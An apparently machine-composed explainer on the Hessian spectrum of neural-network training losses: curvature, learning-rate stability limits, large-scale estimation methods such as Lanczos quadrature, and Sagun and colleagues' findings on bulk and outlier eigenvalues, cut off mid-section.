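# The Hessian spectrum of neural network training: what it shows about the loss landscape and how it can shape the training objective

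## What is the Hessian of a training loss, and what do its eigenvalues say?

The Hessian of a neural network's training loss is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's weights. It describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Each of its eigenvalues measures the curvature in one direction, and together the eigenvalues make up the spectrum. Curvature limits how large a training step can safely be and how fast training can go. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, also note a conjecture that curvature influences how well a network performs on new data. Interest in the whole spectrum grew after Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, described its odd shape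 in small networks, with a bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few outliers well away from it.

### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of adjustable numbers, the weights. Small research networks have a few thousand of them and large language models have billions. For each training example, a loss function puts a number on how far the network's output lies from the desired answer, for instance the squared difference between the two. The training loss is the average over all N examples:

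L(w) = (1/N) · [ℓ₁(w) + ℓ₂(w) + … + ℓ_N(w)]

Here w is the full list of weights and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Because the data are fixed, L depends only on w, so we can think of it as a surface whose height at each setting of the weights is the loss there. This surface is called the loss landscape. It looks like hilly terrain when there are two weights, and the same calculus applies when there are a billion, though nobody can picture that surface.

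The gradient, written g or ∇L, is the list of slopes of L with respect to each weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a step the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η is a positive number that scales the step. Calculating the gradient over an entire dataset usually takes too much compute, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of the data, called a mini-batch. Even so, researchers, including Ghorbani and colleagues, usually study the Hessian of the full average loss L.

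### The matrix of second derivatives

The entry of the Hessian H in row i and column j is ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ, the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. The order of differentiation makes no difference, so H is symmetric. Its main use is in the second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss after a small change d in the weights:

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd

This is the many-variable version of the school formula f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + f′(x)d + ½f″(x)d². The term gᵀd is the slope's contribution and ½dᵀHd is the curvature's. (Sagun and colleagues print the expansion without the ½. The factor matters: without it, the largest stable learning rate derived below would come out at half its true value.)

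An eigenvector of H is a direction q that H only stretches, without turning it: Hq = λq. The number λ is the eigenvalue. Along a unit eigenvector the curvature term is very simple, since a step of length s adds ½λs² to the loss. Every symmetric matrix has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues, which gives the spectral decomposition

H = QΛQᵀ

where the columns of Q are the eigenvectors and Λ is a diagonal matrix holding the eigenvalues. Geometrically, Q rotates the coordinate axes until they line up with the eigenvectors. In the rotated coordinates the off-diagonal entries vanish, and the curvature in one direction no longer mixes with the curvature in another. For any other direction v, the curvature is vᵀHv/vᵀv, a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so no direction curves upwards more steeply than the one with the largest eigenvalue.

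The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H, λmax, is called the sharpness. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, but note that the word has had other meanings. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the diagonal entries of H. Dividing it by the number of weights gives the average curvature over random directions. The trace can be large even when the sharpness is modest, for example when a million directions each curve slightly.

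A network with two weights can show what the signs of the eigenvalues mean. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and its only training example has input 1 and target 1. The loss is L = (ab − 1)², and the Hessian has diagonal entries 2b² and 2a² and off-diagonal entries 4ab − 2.

At a = b = 1 the output is exactly right and the loss is zero. All four entries of H equal 2, so its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The eigenvalue 4 corresponds to increasing a and b together, and 0 corresponds to increasing one while decreasing the other by the same amount, which leaves the product unchanged to first order. The gradient is also zero at a = b = 0, but the eigenvalues there are 2 and −2. The loss rises if a and b move in opposite directions and falls if they move together, so this is a saddle point, and gradient descent that starts exactly there stays there.

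A point with zero gradient is a local minimum if every eigenvalue is positive, a local maximum if every eigenvalue is negative, and a saddle if some are positive and others negative. Local maxima are unusual in neural network training, according to *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of Grosse's course notes from the University of Toronto. If some eigenvalues are zero and none are negative, the second derivatives don't determine which type of point it is. For example, w⁴ and −w⁴ both have zero slope and zero curvature at w = 0, but the first has a minimum there and the second has a maximum.

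A Hessian with at least one zero eigenvalue is singular, or degenerate. Sagun and colleagues give two reasons why this matters. Newton-type methods, which use second derivatives to choose their steps, mostly need a non-degenerate Hessian (the basic version multiplies the gradient by the inverse of H, and a singular matrix has no inverse). Some proofs that gradient methods end up at minima also assume non-degeneracy, which nobody had tested on real networks. The assumption is doubtful because a network with more weights than it needs will have many directions like the flat one above, along which changing the weights doesn't change the loss.

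### Gradient descent on a quadratic

Suppose for the moment that the loss is exactly quadratic, with a minimum at the point m. The gradient at w is then H(w − m), and one step of gradient descent gives

w_new − m = (I − ηH)(w − m)

where I is the identity matrix. Now measure the displacement from m along the eigenvectors, and let zᵢ be its coordinate along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. Since H simply multiplies that coordinate by λᵢ, the update splits into separate one-dimensional problems:

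zᵢ ← (1 − ηλᵢ) zᵢ

After k steps the coordinate is (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵏ times its starting value. Everything about the speed and stability of gradient descent on a quadratic follows from this one multiplier. Grosse, in *A Toy Model*, works through the cases with zero or positive curvature, and Grosse adds the negative one:

| Value of ηλ | Multiplier 1 − ηλ | Behaviour of the coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | above 1 | grows, moving away from the saddle |
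| 0 | 1 | stays where it started |
| between 0 and 1 | between 0 and 1 | shrinks steadily |
| between 1 and 2 | between −1 and 0 | changes sign at each step but shrinks |
| 2 | −1 | flips back and forth forever |
| above 2 | below −1 | flips sign and grows without limit |

So if the curvature is nowhere negative, gradient descent is stable only when ηλ is below 2 for every eigenvalue, which comes down to

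η < 2/λmax

The sharpest direction alone sets this limit on the learning rate, which can make progress along flat directions slow. For example, the loss L = ½(100x² + y²) has a Hessian with eigenvalues 100 and 1, so the limit is 2/100 = 0.02. With η = 0.019, each step multiplies x by 1 − 1.9 = −0.9 and y by 1 − 0.019 = 0.981. After 100 steps, x has shrunk to about 0.00003 of its starting value, but y has only shrunk to about 0.15. It takes roughly 550 steps to shrink y as much as the first 100 shrank x. With a learning rate of 0.021, y would shrink slightly faster, but x would grow in magnitude by 10% at every step and reach nearly 14,000 times its starting value after 100 steps.

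The same example shows why a loss curve often falls quickly at first and then slowly. At the starting point x = y = 1, the loss is 50.5, and nearly all of it comes from x. After 100 steps the loss is about 0.011, nearly all from y.

The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest positive one is the condition number, which is 100 in this example. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) shows that the best fixed learning rate for a quadratic is 2/(λmin + λmax), at which the sharpest and flattest directions shrink equally fast. Here that rate is 0.0198, and both coordinates are still at about 0.14 after 100 steps. Plain gradient descent is therefore slow when the eigenvalues are widely spread, even with a well-tuned learning rate. *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by Estimation of Hessian's Eigenvectors* (LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter, 1992) gives an older rule, which sets η to 1/λmax.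 This removes the error in the sharpest direction in one step, but it moves the flat directions at only about half the speed that stability allows.

The limit 2/λmax applies to repeated steps, and a single larger step can still lower the loss. In the example, suppose the weights are at x = 0.001 and y = 1, so that the gradient lies mostly in the flat direction. One step with η = 1, fifty times the limit, takes y to zero and lowers the loss slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. The next step at the same η raises the loss to about 4,800. For one step of gradient descent, the limit depends on the curvature along the gradient. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) expresses this curvature as an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by how much of the gradient lies along each eigenvector. The paper cites earlier work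 in which the learning rate that first raised a network's loss was as high as 40/λmax.

Sharpness also does not determine how fast a network trains. Ghorbani and colleagues compared two almost identical networks that differed only in how they computed the statistics for batch normalisation, a technique that rescales a network's internal signals. Their largest eigenvalues were almost exactly the same, but one network trained far faster.

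### The objective and the optimiser

The objective is the quantity that training is meant to minimise, here the loss L, and the optimiser is the procedure for minimising it, such as gradient descent. The Hessian is a property of the objective. The stability limit depends on both the objective and the optimiser, so changing the optimiser can change the limit even when the loss function stays the same.

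Momentum is the simplest such change. Instead of stepping along the current gradient, the optimiser keeps a running sum v of past gradients, which it discounts by a factor β at each step, and steps along that:

v ← βv + g, then w ← w − ηv

On a quadratic, momentum with coefficient β raises the largest stable learning rate from 2/λmax to (2 + 2β)/λmax. In the 100-to-1 example with β = 0.9, the limit rises from 0.02 to 0.038. Training can speed up by more than this increase suggests. With the best learning rate and β, Goh's formulas show that the error is eventually multiplied by about 0.82 at each step, against 0.98 for the best plain gradient descent. Momentum does not change the eigenvalues or the minimum of the loss. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which give each weight its own step size, also leave the objective unchanged, but their stability depends on the eigenvalues of a rescaled,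 or preconditioned, Hessian.

Changing the objective is a different kind of intervention because it can move the minimum. Adding the term ½c(x² + y²) to the example adds c to both eigenvalues, and with c = 9 the condition number falls from 100 to about 11. The minimum stays at zero in this example. In most problems, the optimiser would converge faster but to a different minimum, because the extra term pulls the weights towards zero whether or not that suits the data.

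### Where the quadratic picture fails

A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so the Hessian at one point describes the surface only nearby. A step with η below 2/K is still guaranteed to lower the loss if the curvature stays below K all the way from the old weights to the new ones. But checking this condition requires knowing the curvature at points the optimiser has not yet visited.

*Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-weight example in which the second-order approximation wrongly predicts that gradient descent will diverge. The loss is e^(−x)y², a valley along the x-axis that becomes flatter as x increases. At x = 0 on the valley floor, the second-order approximation is y², with curvature 2 across the valley. With a learning rate of η = 1.5, the approximation predicts that y will double in size at every step, going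 from 0.5 to 8 in four steps. On the real surface, gradient descent from x = 0 and y = 0.5 takes y to −1, then 1.06, then 0.28, then 0.14. The early swings across the valley increase x, which moves the weights to a flatter part of the valley where the same learning rate is stable.

In real networks the curvature can change enormously during training, and it often increases. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG, a standard image-recognition network, with steps small enough to approximate continuous motion down the slope. The sharpness rose from 6.3 at the start to a peak of 2,227.6, so the largest stable learning rate under the quadratic rule fell from about 0.32 to about 0.0009. In their experiments, resetting η to 1/λmax at each step did clearly worse than fixing it at one over the initial sharpness. They also found that ordinary full-batch gradient descent tends to settle at the "edge of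 stability", with sharpness at or just above 2/η. The quadratic model predicts divergence there, but the real loss keeps falling over longer stretches.

The Hessian also depends on the data. The loss L is an average over examples, so H is the average of the examples' Hessians, and a different set of examples gives a different matrix at the same weights. Each step of SGD uses the gradient of one mini-batch's loss, so it responds to the curvature of that loss. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, explain that full-batch sharpness can level off far below 2/η in mini-batch training, so a value well below 2/η does not show that training is far from instability. They instead track the curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's own gradient, averaged over batches.

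Changing the kind of data can affect curvature much more than changing the batch. Kalra and colleagues computed training updates for OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, from various mixtures of general web text and mathematics. Without changing the weights, they measured how far the model could move along each update before its loss on a given kind of text began to rise, and converted that distance into a curvature. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the curvature for web text was about ten times that for the other evaluation tasks. Adding web text to the mixture lowered the curvature for web text.

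## How can the spectrum be measured when the matrix is too large to store?

A network with n weights has a Hessian with n² entries. For 15,910 weights, that is about 253 million entries, or roughly a gigabyte at four bytes each. ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, has over 11 million weights, and its Hessian would need about 500 terabytes. The Hessian of a language model with seven billion weights would need about 200 million terabytes. Using the Hessian's symmetry only halves these numbers. Computing every eigenvalue of a stored matrix is harder still, because the time grows as n³.

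Researchers therefore avoid building the matrix. Most of the methods below only multiply it by chosen vectors, and one uses only values of the loss.

### Hessian-vector products

Let v be a vector with one entry per weight. The product Hv describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along v. For a small number r,

∇L(w + rv) = ∇L(w) + rHv + terms of order r²

This suggests a simple recipe: compute the gradient at two nearby points, subtract, and divide by r. Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, explains why the recipe is fragile. The r² terms are negligible only if r is small, but then the two gradients are nearly identical and their difference has few correct digits. Pearlmutter's solution is to take the limit:

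Hv = d/dr ∇L(w + rv), evaluated at r = 0

This means applying the ordinary rules of differentiation to every line of the program that computes the gradient. The resulting program computes Hv without approximation and takes about as much computation as computing the gradient. Its time and memory grow with n, not n².

For the two-weight network from the previous section, the loss (ab − 1)² has gradient components 2b(ab − 1) and 2a(ab − 1). Multiplying H by v = (1, 0) means differentiating both components with respect to a, which gives 2b² and 4ab − 2. At a = b = 1 both equal 2, so Hv = (2, 2), the first column of the Hessian. The subtraction method with r = 0.001 gives (2, 2.002), close to the exact product.

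Modern software does the differentiation automatically. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) describes the usual method, which computes vᵀ∇L, the slope of the loss along v, and then takes the gradient of that number. Since v is fixed, this gradient is Hv.

The same Hessian-vector product works for the preconditioned Hessian that governs Adam. Adam divides each weight's step by that weight's own scale factor, so multiplying a vector v by the preconditioned Hessian means dividing each entry of v by the square root of its weight's factor, multiplying by H, and dividing by the same square roots again. For a loss averaged over a whole dataset, each product requires a pass through all the data, so the number of products largely determines how much compute a measurement takes.

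### The largest eigenvalue and the trace

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of greatest magnitude. It starts from a random vector v, then repeatedly replaces v with Hv and rescales it to length one. Each multiplication scales the component of v along an eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so v gradually aligns with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is greatest in magnitude. The number vᵀHv then approximates that eigenvalue.

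How fast this works depends on the gap between the top two eigenvalues. If the starting components are equal and the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, one product makes the first component 100 times the second. If the eigenvalues are 100 and 95, reaching that ratio takes about 90 products. Kalra and colleagues note that iterative solvers can need hundreds of products on real networks and sometimes fail to converge.

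Power iteration can also converge to a large negative eigenvalue, which is not the sharpness. If it returns −50, a second run on H + 50I gives the sharpness plus 50, because adding 50I raises every eigenvalue by 50, so that none is negative, and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged. Power iteration can find further eigenvalues one at a time by removing the directions already found. This is practical for a handful of outliers but not for the millions of eigenvalues in the bulk.

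Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace of H by averaging zᵀHz over several random vectors z, whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. In zᵀHz, each diagonal entry of H is multiplied by zᵢ² = 1, while each off-diagonal entry is multiplied by zᵢzⱼ, which averages to zero. The expected value is therefore the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the trace. For the two-weight network at a = b = 1, zᵀHz is 8 for z = (1, 1) and 0 for z = (1, −1). Their average is 4, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues, 4 and 0.

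The error of this estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of vectors, so halving it takes four times as many. Positive and negative curvature cancel in the trace. At the saddle a = b = 0, for example, the eigenvalues are 2 and −2, so the trace is zero, as it is on a flat surface. The same products Hz can distinguish the two cases, because their squared length averages to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is 8 at the saddle and 0 on a flat surface.

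### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

Seeing the bulk and the outliers together requires the spectral density, in which each eigenvalue contributes a share of 1/n. To turn it into a smooth curve, Ghorbani and colleagues replace each eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve of variance σ². The height of the curve at a point t is then

φ(t) = (1/n) · [f(λ₁) + f(λ₂) + … + f(λₙ)]

where f is a bell curve centred at t. The sum in brackets is the trace of f(H), a matrix with the same eigenvectors as H and with eigenvalues f(λᵢ). Hutchinson's idea therefore applies again. For a random vector v of length one,

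vᵀf(H)v = (vᵀq₁)²f(λ₁) + … + (vᵀqₙ)²f(λₙ)

Each eigenvalue now has a random weight (vᵀqᵢ)², which is 1/n on average. Nobody knows these n weights and eigenvalues individually, but the Lanczos algorithm can summarise them with a small number m of well-chosen points. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random vector and scale it to length one. Call it q₁.
2. Compute Hq₁ and record α₁ = q₁ᵀHq₁. Subtract α₁q₁ from Hq₁, record the length of the remainder as β₁, and scale the remainder to length one to get q₂.
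3. Continue for m steps, each time subtracting the components along the earlier vectors. Because H is symmetric, only the two most recent vectors matter in exact arithmetic.
4. Build an m × m matrix T with the α values on its diagonal, the β values immediately beside the diagonal, and zeros elsewhere.
5. Find the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of T, which is easy because T is small. The eigenvalues are the nodes, and the squared first entry of each eigenvector is that node's weight.
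6. Repeat with k random vectors, place a bell curve of the right weight at every node, and average the results.

Suppose a Hessian has eigenvalues 100, 1, 0 and 0, and the starting vector has a component of ½ along each eigenvector. Two Lanczos steps give α₁ = 25.25, β₁ = 43.16 and α₂ = 75.07. The resulting nodes are 99.99, with weight 0.25, and 0.33, with weight 0.75. So two Hessian-vector products locate the outlier and show that it makes up a quarter of the spectrum. The node at 0.33 combines the other three eigenvalues and lies near their mean. A third step would separate the 1 from the zeros.

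In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) offer a similar picture of the general case, which they call imprecise but useful. In this picture, each node represents a group of eigenvalues, and its weight is the group's total weight. The nodes and weights are guaranteed to give the correct average for every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1. A bell curve is not a polynomial, but the method works well when such a polynomial approximates it closely, and narrower bell curves need more steps.

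The method never has to find the polynomial, which is a large advantage. Ghorbani and colleagues compared it with an alternative that constructs an explicit approximation from Chebyshev polynomials. With the same number of matrix-vector products, the alternative produced artefacts that hid almost every detail of the spectrum. Even a polynomial of degree 500 differed visibly from the bell curve it was approximating.

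The nodes and weights from a single run can also be reused to estimate the trace of any number of functions of the matrix, as the thesis *Make the most of what you have* (2025) points out. But the error falls only with the square root of k, and specialised trace estimators such as Hutch++ do better. The same run can also be used to estimate the share of negative eigenvalues. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) estimates this share using a threshold of one thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, λmax, so an error in the estimate of λmax also affects the estimated share.

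### Accuracy and cost

Ghorbani and colleagues tested their system on a network small enough for the exact spectrum to be computed. The network had 15,910 weights and one hidden layer of 20 units, and they trained it on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. With 90 Lanczos steps, 10 random vectors and σ² = 10⁻⁵, the area between the estimated and exact curves (the L1 error) was about 0.0012, compared with an area of 1 under each curve. The estimate also recovered the outliers, which lay between 0.4 and 10.

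This is very accurate, but both curves had the same smoothing. The bell curves have a standard deviation of about 0.003, so an eigenvalue of exactly zero looks the same in the picture as one of 0.001. A tall spike at zero therefore shows that many directions are nearly flat, but doesn't prove that the Hessian is singular.

Random vectors add a different kind of error, which affects outliers more than the bulk. In the bulk, each node represents many eigenvalues, and their random weights average out. Meterez and colleagues found that a single random vector was enough for a language model with 168 million weights, and that the number of Lanczos steps was the bottleneck. A lone outlier's weight should be 1/n, but without this averaging, an estimate from one vector is typically off by almost that much. A short run can therefore locate an outlier accurately but still give a poor estimate of how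 many eigenvalues are there.

Almost all the computing time goes to the Hessian-vector products. Ghorbani and colleagues needed about 20 hours to compute 90 Lanczos steps for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs. A run from one random vector took about half as long as training the network. For Inception V3, which has 27 million weights, the computation took about three days.

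Using less data reduces computation and often seems to have little effect on the measured spectrum. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between spectra computed on 10 million and 100 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), even among very small eigenvalues. But the data must stay the same throughout a run of the Lanczos algorithm, which assumes that every product uses the same matrix, because a new mini-batch changes the matrix. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) holds the mini-batch fixed within each run and draws a new one only between runs. Ghorbani and colleagues also removed other sources of randomness, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

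### Models spread over many GPUs

Large language models don't fit on one GPU, so training software splits their weights into shards, one per GPU. Standard Hessian-vector routines tend to make every GPU collect the full set of weights, which loses the memory savings from sharding. Exact products also need second derivatives, and Kalra and colleagues note that fast routines such as Flash Attention, which speeds up a central part of language models, typically have no code to compute them.

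Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, go back to subtracting gradients, but they step in both directions:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

Stepping in both directions cancels the largest error in the one-sided method. In the two-weight example, a step of 0.001 gives (2, 2) exactly. Each GPU shifts its shard of the weights by its part of εv, and the software computes an ordinary gradient. The GPUs then shift their shards the other way for a second gradient and restore the original weights. Each product requires two gradient passes and a little arithmetic. With a 32-billion-weight Qwen language model and a batch of 64 text sequences, one product took 9.4 seconds on a machine with eight GPUs.

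The best step size ε is a compromise, because the error from ignoring higher derivatives grows as ε² while the rounding error grows as 1/ε. In float32, a number format with about seven significant digits, Granziol and Juarev put the best ε between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² and the typical error near 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, which has two or three digits, the best ε is around 0.1 and the error near 10⁻². These are absolute errors for a v of length one, and they depend on the sizes of the gradient and the higher derivatives.

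Their own experiment on Pythia-160M, a small language model, suggests treating these step sizes as a starting point. Clear outliers appeared for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix, with no distinct outliers, even though 10⁻² is within the recommended range for float32. A badly chosen ε can therefore produce a plausible spectrum that lacks the outliers, its most important feature, and the only way to guard against this is to try several values.

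### Lost orthogonality and too few steps

In exact arithmetic, every Lanczos vector is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, but rounding errors gradually destroy this property. Once a node has converged to an eigenvalue, the corresponding eigenvector can reappear in later vectors, and the algorithm finds the same eigenvalue again. Numerical analysts call these copies ghost eigenvalues. Someone counting nodes may mistake one outlier for several, and each copy uses up a step that could have resolved another part of the spectrum.

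The remedy is re-orthogonalisation, which subtracts the components along all earlier vectors at each step and so requires keeping every vector in memory. Meterez and colleagues found that the plain recurrence lost accuracy after about 100 steps whatever the number format, so they stored all 1,200 vectors, which took about 750 gigabytes across 16 GPUs. Storing them in a 16-bit format made the results worse. But Granziol and Juarev saw only minimal changes on Pythia-160M when they stored the vectors in bfloat16 and kept the other arithmetic in float32. The findings may not conflict, because the two studies used different 16-bit formats and Meterez and colleagues examined much smaller eigenvalues.

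Too few steps leave small eigenvalues unresolved. Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about λmax/m². The table shows the limit this rule gives for their run and three others. The Llama run comes from *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of training with low-precision weights, and the run on OpenAI's 120-billion-weight open model comes from Granziol and Juarev.

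| Network | Weights | Lanczos steps | Re-orthogonalisation | Smallest resolved eigenvalue, as a share of λmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST test network | 15,910 | 90 | full | 1/8,100 |
| Language model of Meterez and colleagues | 168 million | 1,200 | full | 1/1,440,000 |
| Llama 3 1B | about 1 billion | 100 | none in the published pseudocode | 1/10,000 |
| OpenAI open-weight model | about 120 billion | 10 | none | 1/100 |

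The rule overstates the resolution when the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues, because the algorithm must resolve both ends of the spectrum before it reaches the middle. Meterez and colleagues say this effectively halves the number of steps. In that case, the 120-billion-weight run would resolve only eigenvalues above about 1/25 of the largest. Ghosts are unlikely after only ten steps, and Granziol and Juarev saw no obvious sign of them. But each random vector gives only ten nodes for 120 billion eigenvalues, so the run can show roughly how far the spectrum extends but very little about the shape of its bulk. It may even underestimate the extent, because in exact arithmetic the nodes never lie beyond the true largest eigenvalue.

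Using more random vectors doesn't make up for taking too few steps. Li and colleagues used 200 vectors with 100 steps each, or 20,000 products, while Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 products for a random vector and saw much smaller eigenvalues. Using many vectors does give a steadier estimate of how much of the spectrum lies in each range.

Storing the Lanczos vectors also makes it possible to combine them into approximate eigenvectors. Meterez and colleagues used these to see which layers of the network contribute to which part of the spectrum. They also started some Lanczos runs from the gradient instead of a random vector. The weight of each node then measures how much of the gradient lies along the directions belonging to that node.

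### Critical and directional sharpness

Sometimes the useful question is how far the optimiser can move before the loss goes up. Kalra and colleagues answer it without any second derivatives. Let Δ be the current update direction, so that a step changes the weights from w to w − ηΔ. The critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η for which this step raises the loss, and the critical sharpness is

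λ_c = 2/η_c

The search for η_c uses only forward passes, which compute the loss without a gradient. It starts from a guess, usually the previous estimate, and doubles η until the loss exceeds its current value. If the guess already raises the loss, the search halves η instead. η_c then lies between two values that differ by a factor of two. Bisection tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains η_c, repeating until the two ends differ by less than 1/16. The search usually takes five or six forward passes, which made it possible to follow a model as large as OLMo-2 7B through training.

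A second-order approximation shows what the search measures. Along the update,

L(w − ηΔ) ≈ L(w) − ηΔᵀg + ½η²ΔᵀHΔ

When ΔᵀHΔ is positive, the loss returns to its starting value at η = 2Δᵀg/ΔᵀHΔ. Writing this as 2/λ_dir defines the directional sharpness, λ_dir = ΔᵀHΔ/Δᵀg, which takes one Hessian-vector product to compute. For gradient descent Δ is the gradient itself, and the formula becomes

λ_dir = (c₁²λ₁ + … + cₙ²λₙ) / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)

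where cᵢ is the component of the gradient along eigenvector i. This is the gradient-weighted average of the eigenvalues mentioned in the previous section. It equals λmax only when the gradient lies entirely in the sharpest direction, and is smaller otherwise. For adaptive optimisers the same formula holds with the preconditioned Hessian and gradient, although momentum makes it approximate.

If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1 and the corresponding gradient components are 1 and 3, the directional sharpness is (1 × 100 + 9 × 1)/(1 + 9) = 10.9, although λmax is 100. On the quadratic loss ½(100x² + y²), this gradient occurs at x = 0.01 and y = 3. Starting from a guess of 0.1, the search tests step sizes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.15, 0.175, 0.1875 and 0.18125. These six forward passes give η_c ≈ 0.184, so λ_c ≈ 10.8. The limit for repeated steps, 2/λmax, is only 0.02.

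After one step with η = 0.18, the loss falls slightly, from 4.51 to 4.47, but the step overshoots in the sharp direction, and the gradient components become −17 and 2.46. The directional sharpness rises from 10.9 to 98, even though the Hessian stays the same because this loss is quadratic. A change in critical or directional sharpness can therefore come from the curvature, the direction of the update, or both, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

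Kalra and colleagues compared the three measures in a four-layer image classifier. Under full-batch gradient descent, λmax rose steadily towards the stability limit, while critical and directional sharpness stayed almost constant early on and then rose abruptly to the same limit. Tracking only critical sharpness would therefore have missed the gradual rise in λmax. With smaller batches, all three rose gradually from the start.

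## What did Sagun and colleagues find?

The picture of a near-zero bulk with a few outliers comes mostly from two short papers. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016) computed complete spectra for very small networks. A 2017 paper by Sagun and colleagues used larger networks and more varied data, and compared batch sizes. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) lists earlier measurements by LeCun and by Dauphin that also had a bulk and a few large outliers. Sagun's teams went further by changing the network, the data or the training algorithm and observing which part of the spectrum changed.

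The networks in these tests had between 18 and 55,660 weights, few enough to compute the whole Hessian. The largest matrix, from 2017, has about 3.1 billion entries, or 12 gigabytes. The 2016 team built the Hessian from Pearlmutter's exact Hessian-vector products. Because the whole Hessian was computed, these spectra have none of the smoothing or sampling errors that come with the Lanczos method.

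### Digits, random patterns and two blobs

The 2016 experiments started with 1,000 randomly chosen MNIST digits and a fully connected network, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The hidden units were ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. After full-batch gradient descent had converged, nearly all the Hessian's eigenvalues lay at or very near zero. Networks with wider hidden layers had even more eigenvalues there.

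Some of this flatness comes from blank pixels. The corner pixels of an MNIST image are almost always blank, and a first-layer weight attached to a blank pixel only multiplies zero. Changing that weight doesn't affect the loss, so its row and column in the Hessian are zero. Each new first-layer unit adds 784 weights, one per pixel, including the blank ones. In 2017 Sagun and colleagues wrote more generally that a singular Hessian is to be expected when the data vary in far fewer dimensions than the input has, and when the model has more weights than it needs.

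The 2016 team then kept the architecture but replaced the digits with random patterns. The histogram of eigenvalues looked very different, both before and after training. So the spectrum depends on the data even when the weights are still random.

To see the dependence more clearly, they switched to a problem with two inputs. Each example was a point drawn from one of two Gaussian blobs (round clouds of points, densest in the middle) centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the network had to tell which blob it came from. They trained networks with 18, 74, 162, 282 and 434 weights, which corresponds to two hidden layers of 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 units each. Two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, and the extra eigenvalues in the larger networks all joined the cluster around zero. The two outliers therefore made up a ninth of the spectrum in the smallest network and less than half a percent in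 the largest. Training with the squared error instead of the usual classification loss gave the same pattern. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, used the Adam optimiser on the same problem and also found a large cluster near zero and a few outliers.

Sagun and colleagues also computed the Hessian at intervals during training and saw its eigenvalues gather at zero. They then trained one network from more than 5,000 random starting points to learn how much the top eigenvalue varies by chance.

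In the most informative of the 2016 experiments, the team kept the network and the two centres fixed and increased the standard deviation of the blobs until they overlapped. With a standard deviation of 1, for example, about 8% of the points lie closer to the wrong centre. The top two eigenvalues grew by much more than the variation between random starts. The norm of the weights stayed similar, so larger weights can't account for all of the growth.

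This is good evidence that the data affect the size of the outliers, since the architecture did not change. Which property of the data matters is less clear. A classifier that separates its training examples perfectly can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident, and the loss curves less as the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1. Overlapping blobs prevent this. The outliers may therefore have grown because the trained network was still making errors, and another cause of error, such as wrong labels, might have had a similar effect.

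### One outlier per class?

Finding two outliers with two blobs of data suggests that the number of outliers matches the number of blobs, and Sagun and colleagues tested this in their 2017 paper. Their simplest case was logistic regression, which has no hidden layer and converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. When the data formed a single blob, the eigenvalues made one continuous hump, as random-matrix theory predicts for unstructured data. With two blobs, the bulk moved close to zero and one outlier appeared far from it. The outlier was 819.5 with two weights per example, 454.4 with equal numbers of weights and examples, and 92.7 with 50 examples per weight, so it is not a by-product of having too little data. But there was only one outlier, so the number of blobs alone does not determine the number of outliers.

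The main test used k random Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, for k = 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The network had two hidden layers of 30 units and one output per cluster. Sagun and colleagues varied the optimiser (gradient descent or SGD), the type of unit (ReLU or tanh, a smooth S-shaped function) and the spread of the clusters.

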